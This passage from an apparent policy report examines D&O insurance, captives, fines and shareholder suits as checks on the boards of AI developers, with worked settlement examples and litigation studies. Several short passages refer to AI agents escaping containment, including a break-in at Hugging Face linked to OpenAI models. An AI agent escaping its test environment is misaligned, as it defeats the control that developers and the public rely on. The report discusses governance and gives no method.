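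The same problem affects exclusions for professional services, hacking and privacy. Policies also often exclude intellectual property disputes, as Abrams, a claims manager at a D&O insurer, notes in a discussion of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If Alphabet's policies contain a broadly worded exclusion of this kind, its insurers could cite it to contest coverage of Phil Rosen's suit over pirated training data.

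### What cover costs

D&O insurance has been cheap. AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* found that annual premiums at specialist American D&O insurers fell from nearly $15 billion in 2021 to just over $10 billion in 2025. Part of the fall came from weaker demand, as fewer companies went public.

D&O insurance prices in the United States stopped falling in 2026. Among listed companies that renewed their primary policy on the same terms, the share paying more rose from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 (Aon, 2025) to 31% in the first quarter of 2026 (Aon, 2026). The average price rose by 0.6% in the second quarter, after 16 quarters of decline, according to Risk & Insurance's *Primary D&O Pricing Firms Up at Midyear* (2026). Worldwide, prices for financial and professional insurance, which includes D&O, were still 3% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to ECO's *Preços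 dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026).

AM Best warned that margins were likely to shrink, because claims had risen relative to premiums and insurers had set aside too little for 2023 and 2024. These averages give no sign that fear of AI has raised the price of D&O cover in general. They are a poor guide to what the leading AI developers pay, because those developers are a handful of companies among thousands.

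### Fines, and disasters too large to insure

Fine considers regulatory fines the main gap in D&O cover. Standard policies exclude many of them, and the EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia. If its revenue for the whole year were twice that, the largest fine would be about $980 million, which the company would have to pay from its own funds. A shareholder could then sue the directors to recover the money for the company. The directors' insurers might argue that the damages were really a fine, and Side A cover would depend on whether that argument succeeded.

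A catastrophe would far exceed any existing policy. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover an incident on that scale (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

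Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and that the head of the AI insurer Testudo said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Such cover is hard to provide partly because one flawed model could harm thousands of customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an Aon executive who said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 linked claims from one provider's mistake.

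#### Developers that insure themselves

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Semafor noted that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic was already using its own money for part of its copyright settlement. These sums concern claims against the companies, so they do not show how much directors' and officers' (D&O) cover either board has.

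OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the customer it insures, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, which says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for other risks. A captive can cover liabilities that a company cannot pay from its own funds. In 2022 Delaware changed Section 145 to let captives cover directors' liabilities, including derivative settlements, after the price of separate Side A policies had risen sharply, according to Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss*.

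The statute requires the captive's policy to exclude illegal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law, once a final ruling has established them. Payments for current directors and officers need approval from an independent administrator or from one of the decision-makers the statute lists, such as directors who are not parties to the case or outside lawyers. If the captive will help pay a derivative settlement, the notice to shareholders must include that fact.

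That notice matters because a captive brings back the problem that the ban on repayment was meant to prevent. If a captive had provided all the cover in the invented example, the company would in effect have paid the $200 million to itself. It would have lost $80 million overall, with $30 million going to the defence and $50 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A judge who reads in the notice that a captive is paying should give the cash little weight and assess the settlement by its reforms.

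Even a rich developer cannot rely on its cash to compensate victims. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity exceed $600 billion, more than four times the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. Anthropic must pay many of these commitments whether or not it uses the capacity.

### Whether arbitration makes cover cheaper

Supporters of shareholder arbitration expect it to reduce what companies spend on lawyers and insurance, because cases are quicker and the parties exchange fewer documents. A ban on class actions also removes the largest securities claims, and the risk of those claims accounts for much of the price of a listed company's D&O cover. If most small investors never file, insurers pay less and should eventually charge less.

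How much a company saves through arbitration depends on how many investors file. Suppose that a class action costs $30 million to defend and each arbitration costs $500,000. The company spends less on lawyers if fewer than 60 investors bring separate cases, and more if over 60 do. Large funds may also recover a bigger share of their losses alone than a class would. Recent class settlements typically recover 5.4% of losses, so investors who lost $2 billion would receive $108 million. Funds that lost $400 million would cost the company the same amount if they recovered 27% of their losses.

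Insurers also value certainty, which a class settlement provides by ending nearly every claim at once. With arbitration, SpaceX's insurers might instead have to keep money in reserve for years while similar claims wait for a test case. D&O policies generally treat claims over the same facts as a single claim, so hundreds of arbitrations could all draw on one year's limit. If a court refused to honour SpaceX's promise of a full appeal, an insurer would have almost no way to correct a mistaken award. Private awards would also give underwriters less information for setting prices.

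No good evidence yet supports either side. Only SpaceX and Zion Oil & Gas are known to have adopted such terms since the SEC changed its policy, and neither has reported a lower premium as a result. Seaman and Hernandez (2025), in *D&O Liability & Coverage*, give no cost figures but expect shareholders' lawyers to respond by trying to fill arbitration panels with arbitrators who favour investors. Recent changes in D&O prices are not evidence about arbitration, because so few of the insured companies use it. Any saving would be small for oversight claims, which stay in court in both Delaware and Texas and are paid mainly under Side A.

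### Whether insurance weakens oversight

In the fully insured example, ten directors who ignored warnings about a dangerous product pay nothing. The company paid the premium, so shareholders bear even the extra cost of insuring a risky board. A director who expects this has less financial reason to ask hard questions about a safety test.

Without the insurance, people with savings to lose would avoid the boards of AI developers, and the cautious experts those boards most need might be the first to refuse. Damages too large for any director to pay also deter less than their size suggests. Fully insured directors still face years of litigation, questioning under oath and damage to their reputations.

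Insurers could in principle supply the missing pressure by charging careless boards more or refusing to cover them. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the body that writes America's main fire codes, and that car insurers set up the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design. It finds a more mixed record in insurance against hacking. It says underwriters in practice decided how companies protected their systems, but never built a way to verify what customers told them, and so priced the danger without reducing it much.

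Two studies cast doubt on whether D&O insurance improves how companies are run, although neither examined safety. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the industry and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. In a 2011 study of Canadian companies, which have to disclose their cover, Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou found that share prices reacted worse to acquisitions by companies whose directors had more insurance. This suggests protected managers make poorer decisions, although managers who plan risky deals may also buy more cover.

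Competition makes it harder for insurers to be strict. ECO reports that companies renewing policies in the third quarter of 2026 obtained higher limits, smaller retentions and long-term price agreements. An insurer that demanded proof of safe testing from an ordinary listed company would probably lose the customer to a competitor that did not.

Insurers of AI products do ask about governance and testing. CSIS reports that the insurer Beazley requires applicants to answer questions about AI governance before it will cover them. Hindustan Times describes insurers that run simulations to estimate how often a model fails, which amounts to an outside audit. According to Help Net Security, underwriters now request evaluation results and records of human supervision. But most of this insurance covers claims by customers and victims, and its limits are tiny compared with what the largest developers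 could owe.

Strict questions can also backfire. Help Net Security warns that a company's answers may become promises in the policy, and that the insurer can refuse a claim if those answers prove wrong. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny D&O cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement with the government. That might push companies to fix problems quickly, but it might also teach managers to keep bad news out of writing, and boards need that news to oversee safety. Insurers could avoid this by refusing cover only to directors who knew of a problem and hid it from the insurer. Honest reports would then not count against the directors who asked for them.

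Side A insurers have the most leverage over an AI developer. A company with more than $100 billion in cash can do without Sides B and C, but it cannot lawfully use that cash to reimburse directors for a derivative settlement, and its outside directors may refuse to serve without protection. Before selling Side A cover, an insurer could therefore ask for an outside audit of how the company contains its models and a record of what the board did about the findings. A developer that found those terms too strict could turn to a captive insurer, which would probably examine its parent less closely.

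## Keeping out strike suits without keeping out good claims

A strike suit is a weak suit filed because settling costs the defendant less than fighting. Some lawyers file them knowing that directors have little reason to resist a cheap settlement when insurers pay for it. Companies and legislators cite strike suits to justify most limits on shareholder claims, so it matters whether a limit stops good suits as well as weak ones.

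Lawyers, more than shareholders, decide which securities class actions to bring and how to run them. *The Business of Securities Class Action Lawyering* (Choi, Erickson and Pritchard, 2023) explains that most investors have too little at stake to supervise these cases. The lawyers usually earn nothing unless a case produces a fee.

### What a weak claim is worth

Let p be the chance of winning at trial, D the damages, and Cp and Cd the trial costs of the shareholders' side and the defendants. The shareholders' side can expect to gain pD − Cp from a trial, and the defendants can expect to lose pD + Cd. Any settlement between those two amounts leaves both sides better off than a trial would.

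Suppose shareholders sue an AI developer's directors for $200 million over ignored safety warnings. A trial would cost the shareholders' lawyers $10 million and the defendants $20 million. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 4% | 40% |
| Expected damages | $8 million | $80 million |
| Expected gain to the shareholders' side from a trial | −$2 million | $70 million |
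| Expected cost of a trial to the defendants | $28 million | $100 million |

The strong claim should settle for between $70 million and $100 million. The lawyers would lose money by taking the weak claim to trial, so they would rather drop it, and directors who knew that could refuse to pay and wait. Economists have several explanations for why defendants pay anyway.

One reason a weak suit can win a settlement is that defendants have to spend money first. A lawyer can write a complaint from news reports in a few days, but the directors' lawyers might charge $1 million to get it dismissed, and directors who ignored it would lose by default. Settling for $500,000 costs them less. In *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, Bebchuk (1987) credits this explanation to David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell, but thought it explained only small payments, because defendants often need to spend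 very little before the other side must spend too.

Bebchuk's own explanation is that weak suits get settlements because defendants cannot tell which plaintiffs are bluffing. Suppose directors face ten suits that look alike, eight of them strong. If they refuse to settle any, they face eight trials at an expected $100 million each, or $800 million in total. Offering every plaintiff $70 million costs $700 million, so the two bluffers get paid as well. If only five of the ten were strong, refusing would cost $500 million, so the directors would offer less or nothing, and the strong claims would have to go to trial. Weak suits therefore hurt both defendants and shareholders with good claims. The model assumes that the plaintiff knows more about the claim than the defendant does, but in an oversight case the company usually knows more because it holds the minutes.

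Costs also arise in stages. The weak claim is worth $8 million and costs $10 million to try, but once the lawyers have spent $3 million, only $7 million of cost remains, and it pays them to continue. Bebchuk (1996), in *On Divisibility and Credibility*, argued that spreading out costs can make a threat to sue more believable. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, replied that this result depends on the assumed bargaining process and disappears if the parties take turns making offers. Bebchuk and Klement (2009), in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, add that a plaintiff's reputation for going to trial, or its fee arrangement with its lawyer, can also make the threat more believable.

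The lawyers' fee can also keep good claims out of court. A claim that costs $10 million to bring and has a 15% chance of winning $200 million is worth $30 million to the company on average. Lawyers who take 25% would receive an average of $7.5 million, so they would expect to lose money by trying the claim and might accept a poor settlement.

Comparing a claim's value with its cost is an imperfect test of merit. Sichelman (2008), in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, points out that a claim that is certain to win fails the test if the damages are smaller than the legal bill, while a claim with a 0.5% chance of winning $1 billion passes if a trial costs $4 million. Such long shots matter at AI developers because the sums are so large. If investors could claim $22.5 billion over Anthropic's offering, a 0.1% chance of winning would be worth $22.5 million.

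### What each filter does to the numbers

Suppose judges let one in ten weak claims and seven in ten strong claims past a motion to dismiss, and by then the shareholders' side has spent $0.5 million and the defendants $1 million. The table compares this screening with a rule that the loser pays both sides' costs.

| Filter | Weak claim: expected gain | Weak claim: defendants' expected cost | Strong claim: expected gain | Strong claim: defendants' expected cost |
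|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2 million | $28 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| Early dismissal | −$0.7 million | $3.7 million | $49 million | $70 million |
| Loser pays | −$21 million | $9 million | $62 million | $92 million |
| Ownership threshold, if the shareholder meets it | −$2 million | $28 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| Ownership threshold, if not | No suit | None | No suit | None |

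Early dismissal screens claims by merit, cutting the defendants' expected cost by 87% for the weak claim and 30% for the strong one. But a judge can assess only the evidence the shareholder has by then, so the strong claims dismissed are likely to be those whose proof is still inside the company. Defendants also still bear their first $1 million of costs, which is why early dismissal doesn't eliminate small payoffs.

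An ownership threshold screens shareholders only by the size of their stake. A 3% threshold, for example, would stop a pension fund with 1% of the shares from suing even if it had board minutes that strongly supported its claim, while letting a hedge fund with 3% sue without any evidence.

Class waivers and individual arbitration also screen claims by the size of the loss, so they can stop a strong claim and let a weak one through. They matter mainly for claims over false statements. Arbitrating alone costs about $60,000, so an investor who lost $10,000 would not file even with a 90% chance of winning. A fund that lost $20 million could spend $2 million on a claim with a 15% chance of winning, because its expected recovery would be $3 million.

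Making the loser pay deters the weak claim most, so it screens partly by merit. In a derivative suit, however, the shareholder takes the risk and the company gets the money. A fund with 1% of the shares would gain about $2 million if the strong claim won in full, but would face a 60% chance of owing the defendants $20 million. Few funds would sue unless their lawyers agreed to bear that risk. Bebchuk and Chang, in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, showed that when plaintiffs cannot predict the outcome, neither this rule nor the American one, under which each side pays its own lawyers, leads them to the best decisions about suing. Plaintiffs bring some frivolous suits when legal costs are small compared with the stakes, and do not bring some good ones when costs are large.

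#### Delaware's ban

In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a corporation without shareholders, in that case a tennis organisation, could adopt a bylaw making members who sued and lost pay its legal costs, according to Potter Anderson's *ATP Tour, Inc. v. Deutscher Tennis Bund (German Tennis Federation)*. Dozens of companies then adopted similar bylaws, according to Dechert's *Fee-Shifting Bylaws*. Companies presented them as a way to curb meritless suits, but from August 1, 2015, the legislature banned fee-shifting provisions in charters and bylaws for internal corporate claims, which include oversight claims.

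The current text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 109. Bylaws*, also protects a shareholder who brings other claims while "acting in its capacity as a stockholder". It is unclear whether that covers a buyer suing for securities fraud, and the same uncertainty already affects arbitration clauses in Delaware.

Texas takes a narrower approach than a general loser-pays rule. A judge there can order a shareholder to pay the defendants' expenses in a derivative suit if the shareholder sued without reasonable cause or for an improper purpose. This comes closer to filtering suits by merit, because a shareholder who loses a reasonable case brought for a proper purpose does not have to pay those expenses.

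### What the 1995 reform screened out

The best-studied filter is the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which makes fraud suits meet stricter rules before investors can demand any documents. In *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009) studied 219 class actions from 1991 to 2000, over half of them against computer companies. They matched each company with an unsued one in the same industry whose shares had fallen by a similar amount. They then used the suits filed after the reform to model which companies lawyers chose to sue, and applied the model to the earlier cases.

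They classed a suit as a nuisance if it ended in dismissal or settled for no more than 0.5% of the company's market value.

| Companies before the reform, with their matches | Actually sued | Model's prediction under the 1995 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance suits | 50% | 41% |
| Larger settlements | 51% | 36% |
| Larger settlements, no hard evidence before the suit | 48% | 33% |

The fall in nuisance suits could have been chance (p = 0.27), but the fall in suits with larger settlements probably was not (p = 0.03). Lawyers who could not demand documents had turned to cases where someone else had already found hard evidence, meaning that the company had corrected its accounts or the SEC was known to be investigating.

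The earlier *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) was more favourable to the reform. It found that accounting problems helped predict how suits ended after 1995 but not before, and concluded that the act had helped discourage frivolous suits. Both findings can be true, because a filter that favours cases with visible proof will raise the average quality of the remaining suits while excluding good cases whose proof is hidden.

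The 2009 study measures merit by settlement size, which is a rough guide at best. This measure would not work for a company worth $1.9 trillion, because it would count any settlement below $9.5 billion as a nuisance settlement.

### Merger suits and the fees that end them

Merger suits come closest to pure strike suits. A shareholder complains that the merging company left something out of the document it sends shareholders before they vote on the merger. The company adds a few details, which makes the suit unnecessary. The shareholder then drops the case, and the company pays the shareholder's lawyers a "mootness fee" for prompting the additions.

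Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2019), in *Mootness Fees*, examined mergers worth over $100 million that closed between 2003 and 2018. In 2013, shareholders challenged more than 96% of announced mergers. In 2016 the Delaware Court of Chancery said it would stop approving settlements that gave shareholders only trivial information, which mostly sent the lawyers to federal court. By 2018, 92% of the challenged deals faced a suit in federal court and only 5% faced one in Delaware. Lawyers collected mootness fees in at least 63% of those deals, typically $50,000 to $300,000, and most federal judges never reviewed the payments.

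The fees have since fallen to around $75,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fees Pushing $100,000 Fuel Doomed M&A Lawsuits Lawyers Call Easy* (2024), but the suits continue. Sawyer's *Most Supplemental M&A Disclosures Aren't Material* sampled 51 of the largest cash deals announced between January 2024 and May 2026 in which companies had added to their disclosures. Over three-quarters of the additions resembled details that a federal court had found immaterial, and fewer than 0.2% were of a kind that a court had found potentially important. Sawyer advises merging companies, so one might expect her to be sceptical of the suits, but she also admits that dealmakers pay because a fight could delay the closing at far greater cost.

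Courts can filter out frivolous suits by punishing the lawyers who bring them, but this works slowly. Six suits filed in 2017 over the sale of the drugmaker Akorn ended in mootness fees. Ted Frank, a lawyer and Akorn shareholder, challenged the fees, and in March 2025 a judge ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to return $332,500 (Bloomberg Government, *Lawyers That Won 'Worthless' Proxy Concessions Must Give Up Fees*, 2025). By then Akorn had gone bankrupt. The two sides were still arguing over further sanctions in May 2026 (Frank, *Theodore H. Frank's Opposition to Gina M. Serra and Rigrodsky Law*, 2026).

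### Derivative suits that copy a class action

After investors file a securities class action, other lawyers often file a derivative suit over the same facts. In *Piling On?*, Choi, Erickson and Pritchard (2017) studied 264 parallel suits, 94% of them derivative, that accompanied class actions filed between July 2005 and December 2008. More than 80% were filed after the class action. They describe how lawyers can largely cut and paste such complaints, and they found little sign that the copied complaints uncovered new facts. Lawyers spent fewer hours on cases that ended only in governance reforms, and the researchers concluded that such settlements serve to justify fees when there is no money to share.

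The newest figures look similar. Bulan, Davis and Hingorani's *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (2026) examined 164 derivative suits that settled alongside class actions between 2019 and June 2026.

| | Settled with money | Settled without money |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suits | 39 (24%) | 125 (76%) |
| Median payment to the company | $9.2 million | None |
| Median fee for the shareholders' lawyers | $3.1 million | $0.8 million |
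| Median settlement of the related class action | $38.2 million | $12.2 million |
| Related SEC action | 25.6% | 13.6% |
| Related criminal charges | 7.7% | 3.2% |

A fee of $0.8 million in a settlement that brings only reforms is about what the model predicts for a nuisance payment, since paying it may cost less than contesting a motion to dismiss. Some of those reforms may still have been worthwhile, but the figures don't show which. Settlements more often included money when officials had also acted, which suggests that a claim's merit affects the outcome.

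These findings may be too harsh when applied to oversight of AI safety. In a summary of their 2017 study, Choi, Erickson and Pritchard suggest that such suits could matter more at private companies, which seldom face securities class actions, and in cases where the main problem is governance rather than disclosure. Both apply to OpenAI, whose shares do not yet trade publicly.

### Why AI developers invite quick suits

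Lawyers first screen potential cases by looking for a fall in the share price, according to the 2009 study. A 5% fall at a company worth $1.9 trillion is a paper loss of $95 billion. Developers report incidents often, and some reports will coincide with a bad day in the market, so lawyers will have many chances to file. Lawyers who use this screen will also miss an agent's escape that nobody outside the company hears about, however dangerous it was.

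The Hugging Face break-in shows why filing quickly is a poor strategy for a serious claim. A shareholder who sued the day after OpenAI admitted its models' role could have cited little beyond the admission, and a judge would probably have seen one bad accident and a company that owned up to it. The earlier warnings to staff became public only five weeks later, and even those did not show what directors knew. Delaware's three-year filing limit ordinarily leaves time to get the board's minutes, so a serious shareholder loses little by waiting, although delay hurts a lawyer who wants to secure a share of the fee before competitors arrive.

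Shareholders therefore need a way to get some evidence before a court decides whether to dismiss their suit early. For oversight claims, they can demand company records, although SB 21 has narrowed these demands. Investors with fraud claims have no equivalent, but an official investigation may give them the kind of help that earlier plaintiffs got from corrected accounts. California's suit against OpenAI could provide that help if the state's evidence becomes public.

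### Whether suits drain safety work

Companies object that even a weak suit takes money and attention from safety. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues more generally that shareholders themselves lose money and management time to such suits. By the Committee's count, class settlements in 2024 totalled $3.8 billion, and the plaintiffs' lawyers received $1.06 billion in fees and expenses.

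The expense of defending a suit is a minor concern for the largest developers. A $30 million defence would take about 0.02% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September 2026. The loss of engineers' time is a bigger concern, because the few who understand how an agent escaped may have to search their messages and testify while they are still repairing the test environment. Both the expense and the lost time could hurt a smaller developer. But Cohen Milstein, a firm that represents investors, reports in *The PSLRA at 30* that private suits recovered more than $34 billion in one group of major cases, compared with $4.6 billion for the SEC, though neither legal expenses nor recoveries measure safety.

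Lawsuits may also lead companies to write less down. Directors have a reason to keep full minutes, since thin minutes hurt Blue Bell's directors and full ones protected Boeing's. The risk is greater below the board, where an engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read a message may make a phone call instead. Delaware's limits on inspection reduce that risk by keeping most staff messages private unless a claim survives dismissal.

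Weak suits discourage record-keeping most when careful boards pay as often as careless ones, because good minutes then don't help them. A filter that lets well-documented boards win early gives directors a reason to keep good minutes, but a 3% ownership threshold does not, because it protects the board whatever the minutes contain.

### Telling a serious claim from a strike suit

| | More likely a serious claim | More likely a strike suit |
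|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Minutes and reports that the shareholder inspected before suing | News stories or another lawyer's complaint |
| Timing | After the records arrived | Days after the share price fell |
| Directors | Names who received which warning, and when | Makes the same accusation against everyone |
| Reforms sought | Fit the failure, such as a rule that escapes reach the safety committee within 24 hours | A standard list, such as one more independent director and a revised whistleblower policy |
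| Settlement | After the lawyers have seen internal documents | Early, with no money except the lawyers' fee |
| Shareholder | Has held a meaningful stake for years and takes part in the case | Appears in many similar suits |

None of these signs is decisive. Phil Rosen's suit against Alphabet's directors relies on public lawsuits, which is reasonable when the alleged warnings were public. The pension funds that sued Boeing a second time had records, a detailed complaint and large holdings, and still lost. Someone with only 100 shares may have a good claim. The signs are most useful in combination, and they help judges most when choosing which of several lawyers will lead a case and how much to pay them.

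Bebchuk noted that bluffing becomes harder as each side learns more about the other's case. Directors who responded properly to a warning can use this to their advantage by handing over the relevant minutes as soon as a shareholder asks, without waiting for a court order. A lawyer looking for a quick fee then has less to threaten them with, and a shareholder with a serious concern gets an answer.
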